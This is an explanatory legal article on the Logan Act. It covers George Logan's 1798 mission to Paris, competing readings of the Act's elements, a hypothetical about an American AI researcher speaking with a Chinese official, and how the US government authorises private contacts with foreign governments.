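# The Logan Act and the Legal Risks of Unofficial Talks with Foreign Officials

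## What is a Track 2 dialogue, and why did Congress outlaw private diplomacy?

The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for American citizens to deal with foreign governments over disputes with the United States without the US government's authorization. No one has ever been convicted under it. It still matters because private Americans often meet foreign officials, or people with influence over them, to discuss war, trade and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Other laws, all newer and more often enforced, apply to the same meetings.

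### The three tracks

Diplomats sort talks between countries into "tracks", according to who takes part.

Track 1 means official talks between governments. In September 2026, for example, Chinese and American officials held a first dialogue on AI during a round of trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days after that announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with the next round in November.

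Track 1.5 talks are unofficial but include some serving officials, usually in a personal capacity. A China–US dialogue called Track 1.5 since 2023 met for the third time in Beijing on 25 August 2026. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), the participants were Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks, along with American participants such as the Asia Society, a New York non-profit.

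A Track 2 dialogue is an unofficial discussion between private people, often former officials and experts, on matters that concern their governments. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) mentions earlier dialogues of this kind, including a series on AI and international security between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

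People use these labels loosely. In *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the US Institute of Peace (USIP), a conflict-resolution body founded by Congress, the expert Johnny Walsh remarks that academic exchanges and other long-standing kinds of gathering are now often called Track 2. A process can also change track. The talks behind the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track 2 and ended as Track 1. The Logan Act concerns contact with a foreign government or its officers and agents and does not use the track labels, so whether a serving official takes part matters more than what the organisers call the meeting.

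### What people want from unofficial talks

An official who suggests a compromise at a Track 1 meeting has more or less made an offer. The other side can leak it, or accept it and ask for more. Unofficial talks remove much of this risk. Jennifer Staats, another USIP expert, describes officials at Track 1.5 meetings who go beyond their talking points, learn how the other side sees their policies, and test "trial balloon" ideas before they enter the official process. If official talks break down, the unofficial channel may survive. Track 2 participants usually know their government's position, but nobody expects them to defend it. Staats thinks an impasse is sometimes easier to get past without officials present.

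Governments also get deniability, meaning that they can say truthfully that the private participants did not speak for them.

Many of these meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London international affairs institute that devised it. Under Chatham House's wording, participants may use what they hear but may reveal neither "the identity nor the affiliation of the speaker(s)", or of anyone else present. The institute adopted the rule in 1927, according to *Chatham House Rule*, a guide by the research institute Resources for the Future. The rule is only an agreement among the people in the room and gives nobody a legal right to withhold anything from an investigator.

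Staats says that unofficial dialogues work best when they have some connection to the formal policy process. Her colleague Rosarie Tucci says they can make that connection through confidential briefings and memos for officials, or through speeches and op-eds for everybody else. So an American who goes to a Track 2 dialogue on, say, trade in advanced chips hopes that something said there will reach a foreign ministry and change what it does. An effective dialogue comes rather close to what the Logan Act punishes, which is a citizen communicating with a foreign government with the intent to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States.

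Joseph Montville, a former American diplomat, described Track 2 as interaction "designed to assist official leaders" by exploring solutions outside formal negotiation, and a Princeton University policy report adopts his definition. On this view the participants are helping their government, though George Logan, who provoked the Act, also thought he was helping.

### George Logan goes to Paris

In 1798 the United States and France were close to war. Two years earlier the Directory, France's five-man revolutionary executive, had authorised the seizure of American merchant ships that traded with Britain. President John Adams sent envoys to Paris to settle the dispute, but the French foreign minister, Talleyrand, rebuffed them, and his go-betweens wanted a bribe. News of this "XYZ Affair" enraged the American public. The two countries entered the Quasi-War, an undeclared naval conflict fought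 mainly in the Caribbean, and some of Adams's allies in the Federalist party wanted to declare war. The opposition Republicans (not today's party) were friendlier to France. Their leader, Thomas Jefferson, was Adams's vice president because, as the Justice Department's *The Logan Act* (2020) explains, the office then went to the runner-up in the presidential election.

Logan was a Philadelphia Quaker, a doctor who had turned to farming, and a Republican who had served in the Pennsylvania legislature. He sold two pieces of land cheaply to pay for the voyage, signed a power of attorney so that nobody could confiscate his estate while he was away, and sailed for Hamburg in June 1798. His wife, Deborah Logan, described the journey in detail in her *Memoir of Dr. George Logan*.

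Jefferson's letter of introduction, which the Federalists made such a fuss about, is harmless. It certifies that Logan is a citizen of good family and good morals who is about to visit Europe "on matters of business", and it does not mention a mission. The chief justice of Pennsylvania, Thomas McKean, supplied a similar certificate. Logan gained access to officials in Paris through letters from the French consul in Philadelphia to Talleyrand and to Merlin, the Directory's president. Logan told almost nobody that he was going. Jefferson complained, in a letter printed in *The Correspondence of Thomas Jefferson*, that Logan "very unwisely made a mystery of it", which allowed the "war hawks" to claim that he had gone to fetch a French army. Jefferson thought the resulting panic was real.

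The French legation in Hamburg had orders to let no American into France. The Marquis de Lafayette, who was living nearby, persuaded the legation to make an exception for Logan, who reached Paris on 7 August. Talleyrand was polite but unhelpful. Logan then got the Dutch minister to introduce him to Merlin, dined with him, and met several times with the Directors. According to Deborah Logan, they asked him exactly what would convince Americans that France wanted friendship. He said France should promise to receive a new American minister with full honours and, as proof of good faith, immediately end the embargo that held American ships in French ports and free the captured sailors. The Directors suggested that he go home with friendly assurances instead, but he told them this would be useless.

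A private citizen was bargaining with a hostile government by telling it what his country would accept, and on 16 August the Directory lifted the embargo.

It is doubtful that Logan caused this, because French policy had begun to soften before he arrived. Modern editorial notes to *John Quincy Adams to Abigail Adams, 14 September 1798*, a letter from the president's son, then a diplomat in Berlin, trace the change to early July, when a French consul came back from America and Talleyrand used his return as a pretext to press for restraint. The Directory issued a decree against lawless privateers on 31 July, a week before Logan reached Paris. Logan's wife believed he was responsible, as did fifteen Americans at Bordeaux, including captains of the freed ships, who signed an address thanking him. In his reply, Logan credited French policy rather than any private person.

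Logan's role on the trip is also disputed. John Quincy Adams wrote that Logan "publicly gives himself out as an Envoy" of the American opposition and had announced a public mission all the way through Holland. Logan always maintained that he had disclaimed any public authority. The younger Adams was writing from Berlin about a man he despised, so his account doesn't settle the question. He also wrote that Talleyrand had let a loyal American diplomat know, "in an underhand manner", that he was sorry about Logan's visit and wished to negotiate only with the American government. If this is true, Talleyrand was keeping both channels open.

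### "A party of opposition"

Logan landed in November and went to see President Adams. Adams's secretary, William Smith Shaw, was in the room and described the meeting in *William Smith Shaw to Abigail Adams, 18 December 1798*. Shaw was a nephew of the president's wife, Abigail, and no friend of Logan's. By his account, Logan announced that the Directory had become more peaceable and would receive an American minister. Adams asked why, then, it had not repealed its decrees against American commerce, and Logan "stammered" that it was preparing to. When Logan added that American firmness had taught the French a lesson, the president burst out laughing. Yet according to the same letter, Logan told the physician Benjamin Rush that the president had treated him with the greatest civility. Abigail Adams concluded from Shaw's report that Logan was "more fool than Knave", a phrase Mathews (2015)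 uses as the title of *More fool than Knave*.

Logan's news was mostly right, but the Federalists objected to him as the messenger. Elbridge Gerry, the last official envoy to leave Paris, had promised to report the same change in French tone when he got home, and that change eventually persuaded Adams to try diplomacy again.

Adams had set out the objection before he met Logan. On 1 November a merchant back from Paris brought him an unsigned memorial to Talleyrand, supposedly written by Logan, that pleaded for reconciliation. The next day Adams wrote to his secretary of state asking whether the Constitution allowed "a party of opposition" to send its own envoys abroad and seek foreign help in American elections. He suspected that Logan had gone to get something the Republicans could use at the polls. In 1961 a Justice Department lawyer described a diplomatic concern as well, which was that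 Logan's visit let France choose between dealing with the party in power and waiting for the party that might win in 1800. A foreign government with that choice has less reason to settle with the president's envoys. In the decree that lifted the embargo, France professed affection for the American people but complained of their government's hostility, which added to the suspicion.

The evidence that the Republicans sent Logan is thin. He paid his own way, and Jefferson's certificate would have suited any respectable traveller. But the suspicion was understandable, because he was Jefferson's friend, carried letters from a French consul, and wrote to his wife from Hamburg asking her to tell Jefferson and others to encourage a friendly disposition at home.

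### The Act of 1799

On 21 December 1798, Philadelphia voters sent Logan back to the state legislature despite all this. Five days later Roger Griswold, a Federalist from Connecticut, proposed that the US House of Representatives form a committee to draft a penalty for citizens who "usurp the Executive authority" by corresponding with foreign governments about disputes with the United States. He argued that the Constitution gives negotiation to the president, and that private persons have no more right to take it up than to act as a legislature or a court.

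The Federalists also made a more careful argument. Opponents said that a private citizen could not usurp anything, because no private bargain binds the United States. Nathaniel Smith of Connecticut answered that the government would still have to "sit down and form an opinion" on each bargain, and would therefore lose control of its agenda. Samuel Dana, also of Connecticut, insisted that the resolution covered only correspondence that belongs to the executive.

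Albert Gallatin and John Nicholas led the Republican reply. According to the editorial note to *William Smith Shaw to Abigail Adams, 28 December 1798*, they called the wording too vague, opposed any growth in executive power, and thought uncritical support of the government was more dangerous than fondness for France. Critics have continued to call the Act vague ever since.

Griswold's resolution passed 65 to 23, by Shaw's count. The House approved the resulting bill 58 to 36 on 17 January 1799, the Senate passed it 18 to 2, and Adams signed it on 30 January.

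A US citizen, at home or abroad, commits the offence by communicating with a foreign government or its officers or agents, directly or through others, without the authority of the United States. The citizen must intend either to influence what that government does in a dispute with the United States or to defeat a measure of the US government. The penalty today is a fine, up to three years in prison, or both. The original Act set a minimum of six months in prison and capped the fine at $5,000, a cap that Congress removed in 1994. Congress had one man's mission in mind, but the law it wrote covers much more. The text omits Griswold's phrase about usurping executive authority, does not mention parties or elections, and does not require a defendant to have posed as an envoy.

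The House rejected a repeal in 1802, when Jefferson was president. Logan later served in the US Senate and, according to Infoplease's *Logan, George*, subsequently made a second private peace mission, to England, despite the law named after him. The Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act* (2018) reports two indictments in the Act's history, neither of them against Logan.

### Whose reading counts

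Judges have rarely interpreted the Act because there have been few cases, so the opinions of two government offices matter more.

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), part of the Justice Department, interprets the law for the executive branch. In December 2020, at the Attorney General's request, it examined the Logan Act and concluded that the statute is constitutional and that prosecutors may still enforce it. Federal prosecutors treat OLC opinions as binding, but courts do not have to follow them, and a later OLC can withdraw them. The OLC is also part of the executive branch, whose power the Logan Act protects.

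The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions. It keeps the list of designated persons, whose property the United States has frozen and with whom Americans may not deal, and issues licences for exceptions. An organiser is likely to need OFAC's view sooner than OLC's, because it is much easier to check whether a guest is on the list than to determine someone's state of mind.

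Four bodies of law can apply to an unofficial dialogue. Whether a citizen violates the Logan Act depends on what they meant to achieve by talking to a foreign government. Sanctions restrict dealings with listed people and embargoed countries, even when the purpose of the meeting is harmless. Foreign-agent rules require people who do certain work for a foreign government or other foreign principal to register with the Justice Department or notify the Attorney General. Export controls limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including through conversation.

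## What would a prosecutor have to prove under the Logan Act?

OLC set out its reading of the offence in an opinion dated 18 December 2020. It acknowledged that, with so few precedents, officials did not always know what to investigate. The opinion did not appear online until January 2025, according to a list on the Justice Department's *Office of Legal Counsel* page. The academic readings discussed here are older, so where they differ from OLC's, they were not written in response to it.

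A prosecutor would have to prove four things beyond a reasonable doubt:

- The defendant was a US citizen.
- The defendant had no authority from the United States.
- The defendant began or carried on "any correspondence or intercourse", directly or indirectly, with a foreign government or its officer or agent.
- The defendant intended either to influence that government over a dispute or controversy that it has with the United States, or to defeat US "measures".

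In a typical unofficial dialogue, a prosecutor could easily prove that the American participant was a U.S. citizen and that the conversation took place. Proving what that person was trying to achieve would be much harder, and it is sometimes unclear whether the foreign participant counts as part of a government.

### Citizens and their helpers

Only a citizen can commit the offence alone, but a foreigner, such as an employee of a Washington think tank, can face the same punishment for helping a citizen commit it. Federal law treats anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a crime as a principal, and OLC notes that this rule covers the Logan Act. Until 1948 the Act itself mentioned people who counsel, advise or assist, but Congress dropped that wording because the general rule made it unnecessary.

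OLC does not say how this applies to a team of Americans and foreigners. A Canadian who helps an American colleague draft a message to a foreign ministry, knowing its purpose, seems to be an aider, but one who books the flights without knowing about the message does not.

### Whose authority?

OLC reads "authority of the United States" as the authority of the executive branch, which conducts diplomacy under the Constitution. The 1799 text said "the permission or authority of the government of the United States", and OLC does not think the later cuts to that phrase changed its meaning. So the executive can authorize a private citizen's contacts, and has done so in various ways, some quite informal. Members of Congress cannot authorize anyone's contacts, including their own. In OLC's view, they may ask foreign officials for information they need for their legislative work, but they may not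 negotiate.

The law professor Steve Vladeck reads the Act more narrowly in Lawfare's *The Iran Letter and the Logan Act*. He wrote the article in March 2015, after 47 Republican senators signed an open letter to Iran's leaders. He points out that the Act doesn't specify whose authority counts. In 1975 the State Department told Congress that nothing in the Act appeared to stop members from talking with foreign officials as part of their legislative duties. Vladeck also cites the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and he doubts that the Act is constitutional. He concludes that courts would probably not apply the Act to official communications from Congress.

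OLC relies on the same State Department letter but draws a much narrower conclusion from it. The letter concerned two senators who had visited Cuba, one of whom said he had gone "to listen and learn". Rice (2018), in *Nonenforcement by Accretion*, a study of why nobody enforces the Act, also thinks legislators have no general immunity. The statute covers "any citizen", and the Congress that passed it apparently expected to be bound by it.

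OLC and Rice have the stronger argument, because the House debated the bill as a remedy for usurping executive authority. But the dispute is mostly about legislators. A private scholar has no legislative duties, so Vladeck's point about authority would not help a scholar who went to Beijing without permission, though his constitutional objections might.

### What counts as contact?

OLC reads "correspondence" and "intercourse" to mean spoken or written communication, public or private, with a particular recipient. An American who publishes an article about what China ought to do has not communicated with the Chinese government, even if Chinese officials read it. OLC therefore thinks that a Kentucky farmer indicted in 1803 over a newspaper article had not broken the law. It adds that a reading broad enough to cover him would raise serious First Amendment problems.

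Most open letters fall outside the Act for the same reason. The exception is a letter whose circumstances suggest that the writer wants to start an exchange with the recipient.

Whether a message counts as correspondence may depend partly on whether it requires a reply. Attorney General Harry Daugherty seemed to think so in 1922, when he considered the case of Senator Joseph France. The United States had decided not to attend a diplomatic conference in Genoa, and the senator had cabled several foreign leaders, including those of Britain, Germany and Russia, to suggest that they press it to reconsider. In a public letter, Daugherty wrote that it was "not clear" that the cables amounted to correspondence, because they invited a public act by the conference and did not require a reply. He also doubted that they concerned an existing dispute or any specific US measure. He gave the senator the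 benefit of the doubt and declined to prosecute.

OLC disagrees with Daugherty about whether a message needs a reply. The Act punishes a citizen who "commences" a correspondence, so a single message can be enough even if nobody answers it. The message must still be meant to lead to some exchange, which is how OLC distinguishes it from a statement of opinion.

*The Logan Act and its Limits*, by the law professors Hemel and Posner (2017), argues that the Act covers only two-way communication. They reason that private exchanges can produce secret bargains that hinder the president, while public discussion is close to the core of free speech. Rice objects that guilt would then depend on whether the recipient wrote back. The objection seems right, at least for private messages, because it would be odd if an email to a foreign ministry became a crime only when the ministry replied.

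Eugene Volokh, another law professor, expects courts to go further in the defendant's favour. In a 2024 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Trump Didn't Violate Logan Act with Reshare of Old Iran Social Media*, he predicts that a court would limit the Act to "direct one-on-one negotiations" and thinks the Constitution may protect even those.

A conversation with an official at a meeting satisfies this element on both OLC's reading and Hemel and Posner's, because the participants answer each other. The disagreement matters more for what organisers do before and after the meeting. Publishing a joint statement on a website is public advocacy, but sending it to a ministry and asking for comments probably begins a correspondence.

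### Who is an "officer or agent"?

OLC never defines "officer or agent", but it cites a definition of "foreign government" from elsewhere in the criminal code. That definition includes factions and bodies of insurgents in a country with which the United States is at peace, whether or not the US government recognises them. An American therefore cannot use the lack of formal US relations with the other side as a defence.

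A serving ministry official is an officer on any ordinary reading. It is less clear whether this remains true when the official attends "in a personal capacity", as officials at Track 1.5 meetings usually do, and Rice lists the question as unsettled. The label is probably weak protection, because the official returns to the ministry afterwards and the American may be counting on that.

Hemel and Posner would limit "agent" to people who are clearly acting on a foreign government's behalf. An envoy sent by a foreign leader would qualify, but a reporter for the state-owned BBC would not. They note that the Justice Department has generally not treated state-owned media as foreign agents under FARA, the foreign-agent registration law, though the Russian network RT America is a notable exception. They concede that the line is unclear for state enterprises and would give defendants the benefit of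 the doubt.

Their test gives reasonable answers for the people whom an American is likely to meet at a dialogue:

- A professor at a state university draws a government salary, but teaching and research are not acts on the government's behalf. The professor becomes an agent if a ministry sends them to the meeting with a position to present.
- A scholar at a state think tank is a closer case, because preparing advice for the government may be the scholar's job. Instructions to sound out the Americans and report back would make the scholar look much more like an agent.
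- An employee of a private company is normally neither an officer nor an agent. In 1953 President Eisenhower said that Senator Joseph McCarthy had not broken the Act by urging Greek shipowners to boycott communist China, and Hemel and Posner explain this by the fact that the shipowners were private.

It is harder to say whether a state-owned company is an officer or agent of a foreign government. In *Waldron v. British Petroleum Co* (Herlands, 1964), oil companies facing an antitrust suit argued that the plaintiff, an American, had violated the Logan Act by negotiating a contract with the National Iranian Oil Company in 1952. Judge Herlands described the Iranian company as a government "instrumentality", but he did not decide whether that made it an officer or agent. Rice finds the same uncertainty as early as 1896, when Senator Henry Cabot Lodge asked whether the governor of the Bank of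 England was an officer of the British government. Rice also lists foreign legislators, religious bodies and the staff of international organisations as doubtful cases.

In practice, whether the contact is an agent of a foreign government often matters less because the Act covers communication carried on "directly or indirectly." An American who asks a Chinese professor to take a proposal to the foreign ministry is communicating with the ministry, even if the professor is nobody's agent. The same is true of an American who gives a company executive a memo for a minister to read. An American who merely talks to the professor, without planning for the remarks to be passed on, faces much less legal risk.

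OLC also leaves open whether the American must know that the other person is an agent. Even if that knowledge isn't required, a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent to influence a government if the American sincerely thought the conversation would stay within a university seminar.

### Proving intent

Robert Harper, a South Carolina Federalist who supported the bill, gave the House an example that Hemel and Posner quote. Harper said that if Talleyrand invited him to supper and asked about relations between the two countries, he would freely tell him that France's conduct was "highly impolitic" and explain why. He thought this would be legal because he would not intend to meddle in relations between the governments.

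Harper's example is more helpful to people who speak frankly when a foreign official asks for their opinion than to people who travel abroad to offer it. Organisers of dialogues often say openly that they hope to affect policy, and a prosecutor could quote a grant application or briefing note that said so.

Much later discussion relies on a 1915 memorandum by Charles Warren, an assistant attorney general under Woodrow Wilson. Warren wrote that if the "natural and probable result" of a communication would be to influence a foreign government, the law presumes that the speaker intended that result. Hemel and Posner use this reasoning to limit the offence. They say that most private citizens have nothing to offer a foreign government and are unlikely to influence it, so a conviction would require a reasonable expectation of affecting policy in a concrete and immediate way.

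Rice thinks they have misread Warren, who was describing one way to prove intent when a defendant denies it. Warren did not say it was the only way. In Rice's view, an obscure citizen who really means to change a foreign government's conduct is as guilty as a famous one, even with no chance of succeeding.

The text favours Rice, since it requires intent and does not mention results. A defendant's standing would still matter as evidence of intent. A former secretary of state who urges a minister to change course has some reason to expect an effect, and a jury could infer that this was the purpose. The same remark from a graduate student over coffee would be weaker evidence, because it may be only conversation.

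OLC does not adopt either side's account of how likely the influence must be. It says intent can be inferred from the communication, the surrounding circumstances and the defendant's earlier dealings. The prosecutor must also connect that intent to a dispute with the United States or to a US measure.

### A dispute with the United States

A "dispute" in OLC's sense requires a specific matter that is the subject of diplomacy between the foreign government and the United States. General tension between the two countries is not enough, nor is a topic of general debate or a quarrel between a foreign government and a private company.

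In April 1961 Cuban forces captured more than a thousand Cuban exiles during the failed US-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs. A private group, the Tractors for Freedom Committee, whose members included Eleanor Roosevelt and the union leader Walter Reuther, negotiated with Fidel Castro's government for their release. Critics accused the group of violating the Logan Act.

On 20 June 1961 Nicholas Katzenbach, who then headed the Office of Legal Counsel, wrote that there did not appear to be any dispute between the United States and Cuba over Cuba's right to hold the prisoners. In December 1962, during another private effort to free prisoners, his successor, Norbert Schlei, also found no dispute about them and no negotiations between the two governments on the subject. The general hostility between the two countries, which had been at the centre of the Cuban missile crisis two months earlier,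 did not turn every subject into a dispute.

These memoranda are less reassuring in light of another, dated 22 June 1961, in which Katzenbach told the attorney general that the negotiations "might be of doubtful legality" if the president had not indicated that he had no objection. Katzenbach had found no dispute two days earlier, but he evidently did not want to rely on that finding alone. The White House knew about the Cuban talks and tolerated them, which may limit their value as a precedent for other organisers.

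OLC reads "dispute" broadly once the governments are negotiating over a subject. It cites Attorney General Levi Lincoln, who wrote in 1804 that the phrase was "as general and comprehensive as could be used", and Warren, who applied it to every question under official discussion between the two countries. OLC adds that even friendly negotiations can involve competing interests, and therefore a controversy. Hemel and Posner would require something closer to a clash of claims, citing the Kennedy Justice Department's view that the words should carry their customary diplomatic meaning.

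Under OLC's approach, private talks are safest on subjects that governments are ignoring and become riskier once official talks begin. Now that Washington and Beijing have an official AI dialogue, a prosecutor could more easily argue that a topic on its agenda is a dispute.

The State Department drew a similar line in 1917, when Americans wanted to attend a socialist peace conference in Stockholm. It said it would not invoke the Act against people at unofficial conferences that discussed "peace in the abstract". But it refused passports for Stockholm, where some delegates had at least quasi-official status from enemy governments. In an AI dialogue, discussing how countries could verify any future agreement might be the equivalent of discussing peace in the abstract. Discussing the terms Beijing should accept next month would carry more legal risk.

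OLC also says that an intention to interfere in negotiations satisfies the Act "whether to help or to hinder" them, so the defendant need not have been disloyal. This follows from the text, which requires an intent to influence a foreign government "in relation to" a dispute, regardless of which side the defendant favoured. In 1917 Congress copied much of this wording into a law against certain false statements under oath, but that law also requires "injury of the United States", which the Logan Act does not.

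The Logan Act covers people who try to help the US government because even they can disrupt a negotiation. An American who urges Beijing to accept Washington's opening offer may not know that the US negotiators plan to withdraw it, or that they want Beijing to think it has little support in the United States.

### Defeating a US measure

Alternatively, a prosecutor could prove that the defendant intended "to defeat the measures of the United States". The defendant must have wanted to frustrate or obstruct what the US government was doing. Wanting to influence someone in connection with it isn't enough, and a citizen who is trying to make a US policy succeed doesn't violate this part of the Act.

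In another respect, the Act's language on defeating US measures covers more, because it does not require a dispute between the United States and the foreign government. An American who persuades a friendly government to help Chinese companies get around US chip controls has tried to defeat a US measure, even if Washington and that government have no quarrel and have never discussed the subject.

OLC's list of what counts as a "measure" includes policies, positions, laws, treaties and negotiations, if they are concrete enough. Hemel and Posner suggest that the word means a plan or course of action meant to achieve some goal. Rice asks whether it covers presidential doctrines, Olympic boycotts or a refusal to attend a conference, and says reasonable people could disagree.

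*Waldron* is the most useful case on this point. In February 1952 the State Department wrote, in a letter that reached the plaintiff, that private parties should stay out of the dispute between Britain and Iran over Iranian oil. The plaintiff went ahead anyway. Because the letter was phrased as the department's "opinion" and belief, Judge Herlands doubted that it was a measure that could support a criminal charge. That December the department announced that companies could use their own judgement about buying Iranian oil, which made the earlier policy look even less definite. Herlands also raised a separate concern about vagueness but did not have to resolve it.

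This decision is in some tension with the word "positions" in OLC's list. A regulation in force is surely a measure, but after *Waldron* a prosecutor would be unwise to base a case on an official's remark at a press conference, even if it expresses a position.

### Complaints about a private injury

The Act's second paragraph protects a citizen who asks a foreign government, in person or through an agent, to redress an injury the citizen has suffered from that government, its agents or its subjects. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel says this protection applies even if the State Department is separately pursuing the same complaint.

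The limits of the exception came up in 1950, when Colonial Airlines cited the Logan Act as a reason not to take part in a hearing before a Canadian regulator. Secretary of State Dean Acheson answered that the Act applied no more to this hearing than to any other foreign court or administrative proceeding involving an American and an international agreement. He added that if the airline was really worried, it could have asked the State Department, which would have had no objection.

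It is less clear how far someone can go on another person's behalf. The two senators who visited Cuba in 1975 asked Castro to return a ransom that Southern Airways had paid to a hijacker, and to let the parents of the baseball player Luis Tiant visit their son. The State Department thought the exception appeared to cover both requests. Hemel and Posner point out that the senators were hardly agents of the airline or of Tiant in the usual legal sense, but they think the department's generous view fits the 1799 debates. Rice is doubtful, because quarrels over captives can be among the most explosive in foreign relations, and he doesn't think Congress meant to let any volunteer negotiate them.

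The Logan Act lets citizens seek redress from a foreign government for injuries they have suffered, but this exception offers little protection to participants in a Track 2 dialogue. An American scientist could complain to a Chinese ministry that it had confiscated her laptop, but a fear that two countries are heading for an arms race is not a private injury.

### Three remarks to a ministry official

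Suppose a US citizen who researches AI is talking to a Chinese ministry official at an unofficial meeting in Beijing, without authorisation from the US government. Suppose also that Washington has proposed in official AI talks that each country report serious AI incidents to the other within a day, that Beijing has not agreed, and that the two governments are arguing about US chip controls in their trade talks.

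She explains a method for testing whether an AI model will help a user build a weapon. She urges Beijing to accept the American proposal on incident reports. Then she urges Beijing to resist the chip controls by helping Chinese companies get around them. The table applies OLC's reading to these three remarks.

| What the prosecutor must prove | Explaining the test method | Urging acceptance of the US proposal | Urging resistance to chip controls |
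|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No US authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Communication with a foreign officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intent to influence China in a dispute with the United States | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intent to defeat a US measure | No | No | Yes |
| Offence on OLC's reading? | No | Yes | Yes, on either ground |

The explanation of the test method is safe because the researcher wants the official to understand something, and is not trying to change China's position in a dispute. This would change if the two governments were negotiating over which tests to require and she presented her method as a reason for Beijing to hold out. Expert advice has caused trouble before. In 1804 James Madison, then secretary of state, thought that several American lawyers had violated the Act by giving legal opinions that Spain used against American claims. (Explaining a technical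 method can also raise a separate question under export controls.)

On OLC's reading, her support for the US proposal is a crime, even though it is the remark most people would expect to be harmless. She wants to influence Beijing, the subject is under discussion in official talks, and it makes no difference that she agrees with Washington. She would have a better defence if the United States had announced the proposal in a speech but never raised it with China, because there would be no diplomacy for her to interfere in. Hemel and Posner's reading would also let her argue that the governments were working on a shared problem and had no conflicting claims, or that she had no realistic expectation of changing Chinese policy.

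The remark about chip controls carries the most legal risk. The controls are binding regulations, so the *Waldron* problem of an indefinite policy does not arise, and she has asked a foreign government to frustrate them. Her exact words would matter. If she had said only that the controls were a mistake, she would have been criticising US policy, which is not an offence in itself. If she had advised Beijing to demand their repeal at the next round of trade talks, she would have been trying to influence a foreign government in a dispute with the United States, though perhaps not to defeat a US measure by obstruction.

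Under OLC's reading of the Act, she could have published all three remarks in a newspaper article without violating it. Volokh's narrower reading might also protect what she said in the meeting, since she gave advice and did not negotiate. No court has chosen between these readings, and in 2018 the Congressional Research Service described the meaning of the Act's key terms as "very much in dispute." Hemel and Posner note that prosecutors have five years to bring a charge, so a later administration could decide whether to charge her.

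## What counts as permission from the US government?

Permission could have protected the researcher in Beijing, because the Logan Act punishes only a citizen who acts "without authority of the United States". If the State Department had asked her to argue for the American proposal on incident reports, she would have committed no offence by doing so. Her advice on getting around the chip controls would still have been a problem, since permission to do one thing presumably doesn't cover another. The Act doesn't say who can give permission or what form it must take. Most answers come from what officials have done in the past, and a few are only inferences.

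### Why the executive branch?

The Justice Department's OLC starts from the Constitution, under which the president appoints American ambassadors and receives foreign ones. It also cites statements from the years just before the Act. In 1793 Jefferson, then secretary of state, told the French minister that the president was "the only channel of communication between this country and foreign nations". In 1797 Attorney General Charles Lee advised that a foreign minister should take his country's business to the executive, not to the American press.

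When the House debated authority in 1799, it argued over the narrower question of whether the president could use agents whom the Senate had not confirmed. One member wanted to add words making clear that he could. John Nicholas denied that the president had this power. Albert Gallatin thought that anyone the Constitution allowed the president to send would already be acting with the government's authority. The House left the phrase about authority unchanged.

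Presidents have used agents without Senate confirmation since 1789, when Washington asked Gouverneur Morris to talk to the British government. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) reasons that if the president can send a private citizen as an envoy without a formal appointment, the executive can also take the lesser step of allowing a citizen to talk to a foreign government.

Answering the law professor Peter Spiro, Steve Vladeck argued in Lawfare that the Act leaves open whose authority counts. Spiro added a reply to his own Opinio Juris post, *GOP Iran Letter Might Be Unconstitutional. Is It Also Criminal?* (2015). He could not agree that a senator writing to Iran acted with the authority of the United States, and he thought that being a senator made matters worse. Hemel and Posner call the question difficult. They suggest that members of Congress could rely on their constitutional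 power over foreign commerce, at least for fact-finding trips, and note that presidents have grudgingly tolerated "legislative diplomacy" for more than a century.

On OLC's reading, a senator cannot authorize a professor to negotiate, and Vladeck does not argue that a senator can. A letter of support from a congressional committee therefore cannot replace one from the State Department.

### The missing word "permission"

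The 1799 text excused anyone who had the government's "permission or authority". Congress dropped "permission" in 1948, when it reorganised the federal criminal code. On a strict reading, this could mean that a person must be acting for the government, not merely be allowed to act. An official envoy would then be safe, but a scholar whom the State Department had simply allowed to go would not.

OLC rejects that reading. Courts presume that Congress does not change a law's effect when it reorganises a code unless it clearly says so, and the Supreme Court applied this presumption to the 1948 reorganisation in *Finley v. United States* (1989). The House report on the 1948 bill described the edits to the Logan Act as minor changes of arrangement and phrasing. The State Department also continued to authorise private contacts after 1948.

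Hemel and Posner agree, and point out that "authority" can itself mean legal permission. In *The Logan Act: Paper Tiger or Sleeping Giant?* (1966), the Harvard law professor Detlev Vagts also thought that the 1948 edits were not meant to change the Act's substance. The rule of lenity supports this reading too, because the strict reading would expand a crime through edits that Congress described as tidying up. This is one of the safer conclusions about the Act, although it rests on a general presumption rather than a court ruling on this statute.

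### Asking, and being asked

According to OLC, permission has had "no single mode or formality". It is clearest when a responsible official approves the talks or requests them. Bill Richardson, then a congressman, negotiated in Cuba, Iraq and North Korea at the Clinton administration's request. Even George Logan had some official support for his second peace mission, to London in 1810. Vagts writes that the mission would presumably have violated the Act without President Madison's "partial concurrence".

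In 1925 the king of Siam wanted to appoint an American lawyer, Eldon James, as a minister plenipotentiary, a senior diplomatic post. The State Department told James that he did not need its consent to take the job. But if he intended to advise Siam about its disputes with the United States, he would have to write to the secretary of state and request permission.

The department later turned this into a procedure. From 1934 it required Americans who wanted to "counsel, advise, or assist foreign governments" in matters before the department to disclose the circumstances of their employment under oath. Later regulations were meant to standardise how it handled requests to do such work. In 1958 a legal adviser to the Ethiopian emperor's representative in Eritrea made a request, and OLC advised on how the department should authorise that kind of work.

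The State Department revoked the regulations in December 1960 and has since given permission case by case. The old rules covered people assisting a foreign government with business before the department, so they would not have helped most Track 2 participants, such as a scholar who goes to Beijing to exchange views.

OLC also accepts implied permission. This can be an invitation to join an official mission, or a passport or visa approval that the government grants for a specific, stated purpose. An ordinary passport, which states no purpose, presumably doesn't count. Otherwise almost every American who travelled abroad would have permission, and the Act would prohibit very little.

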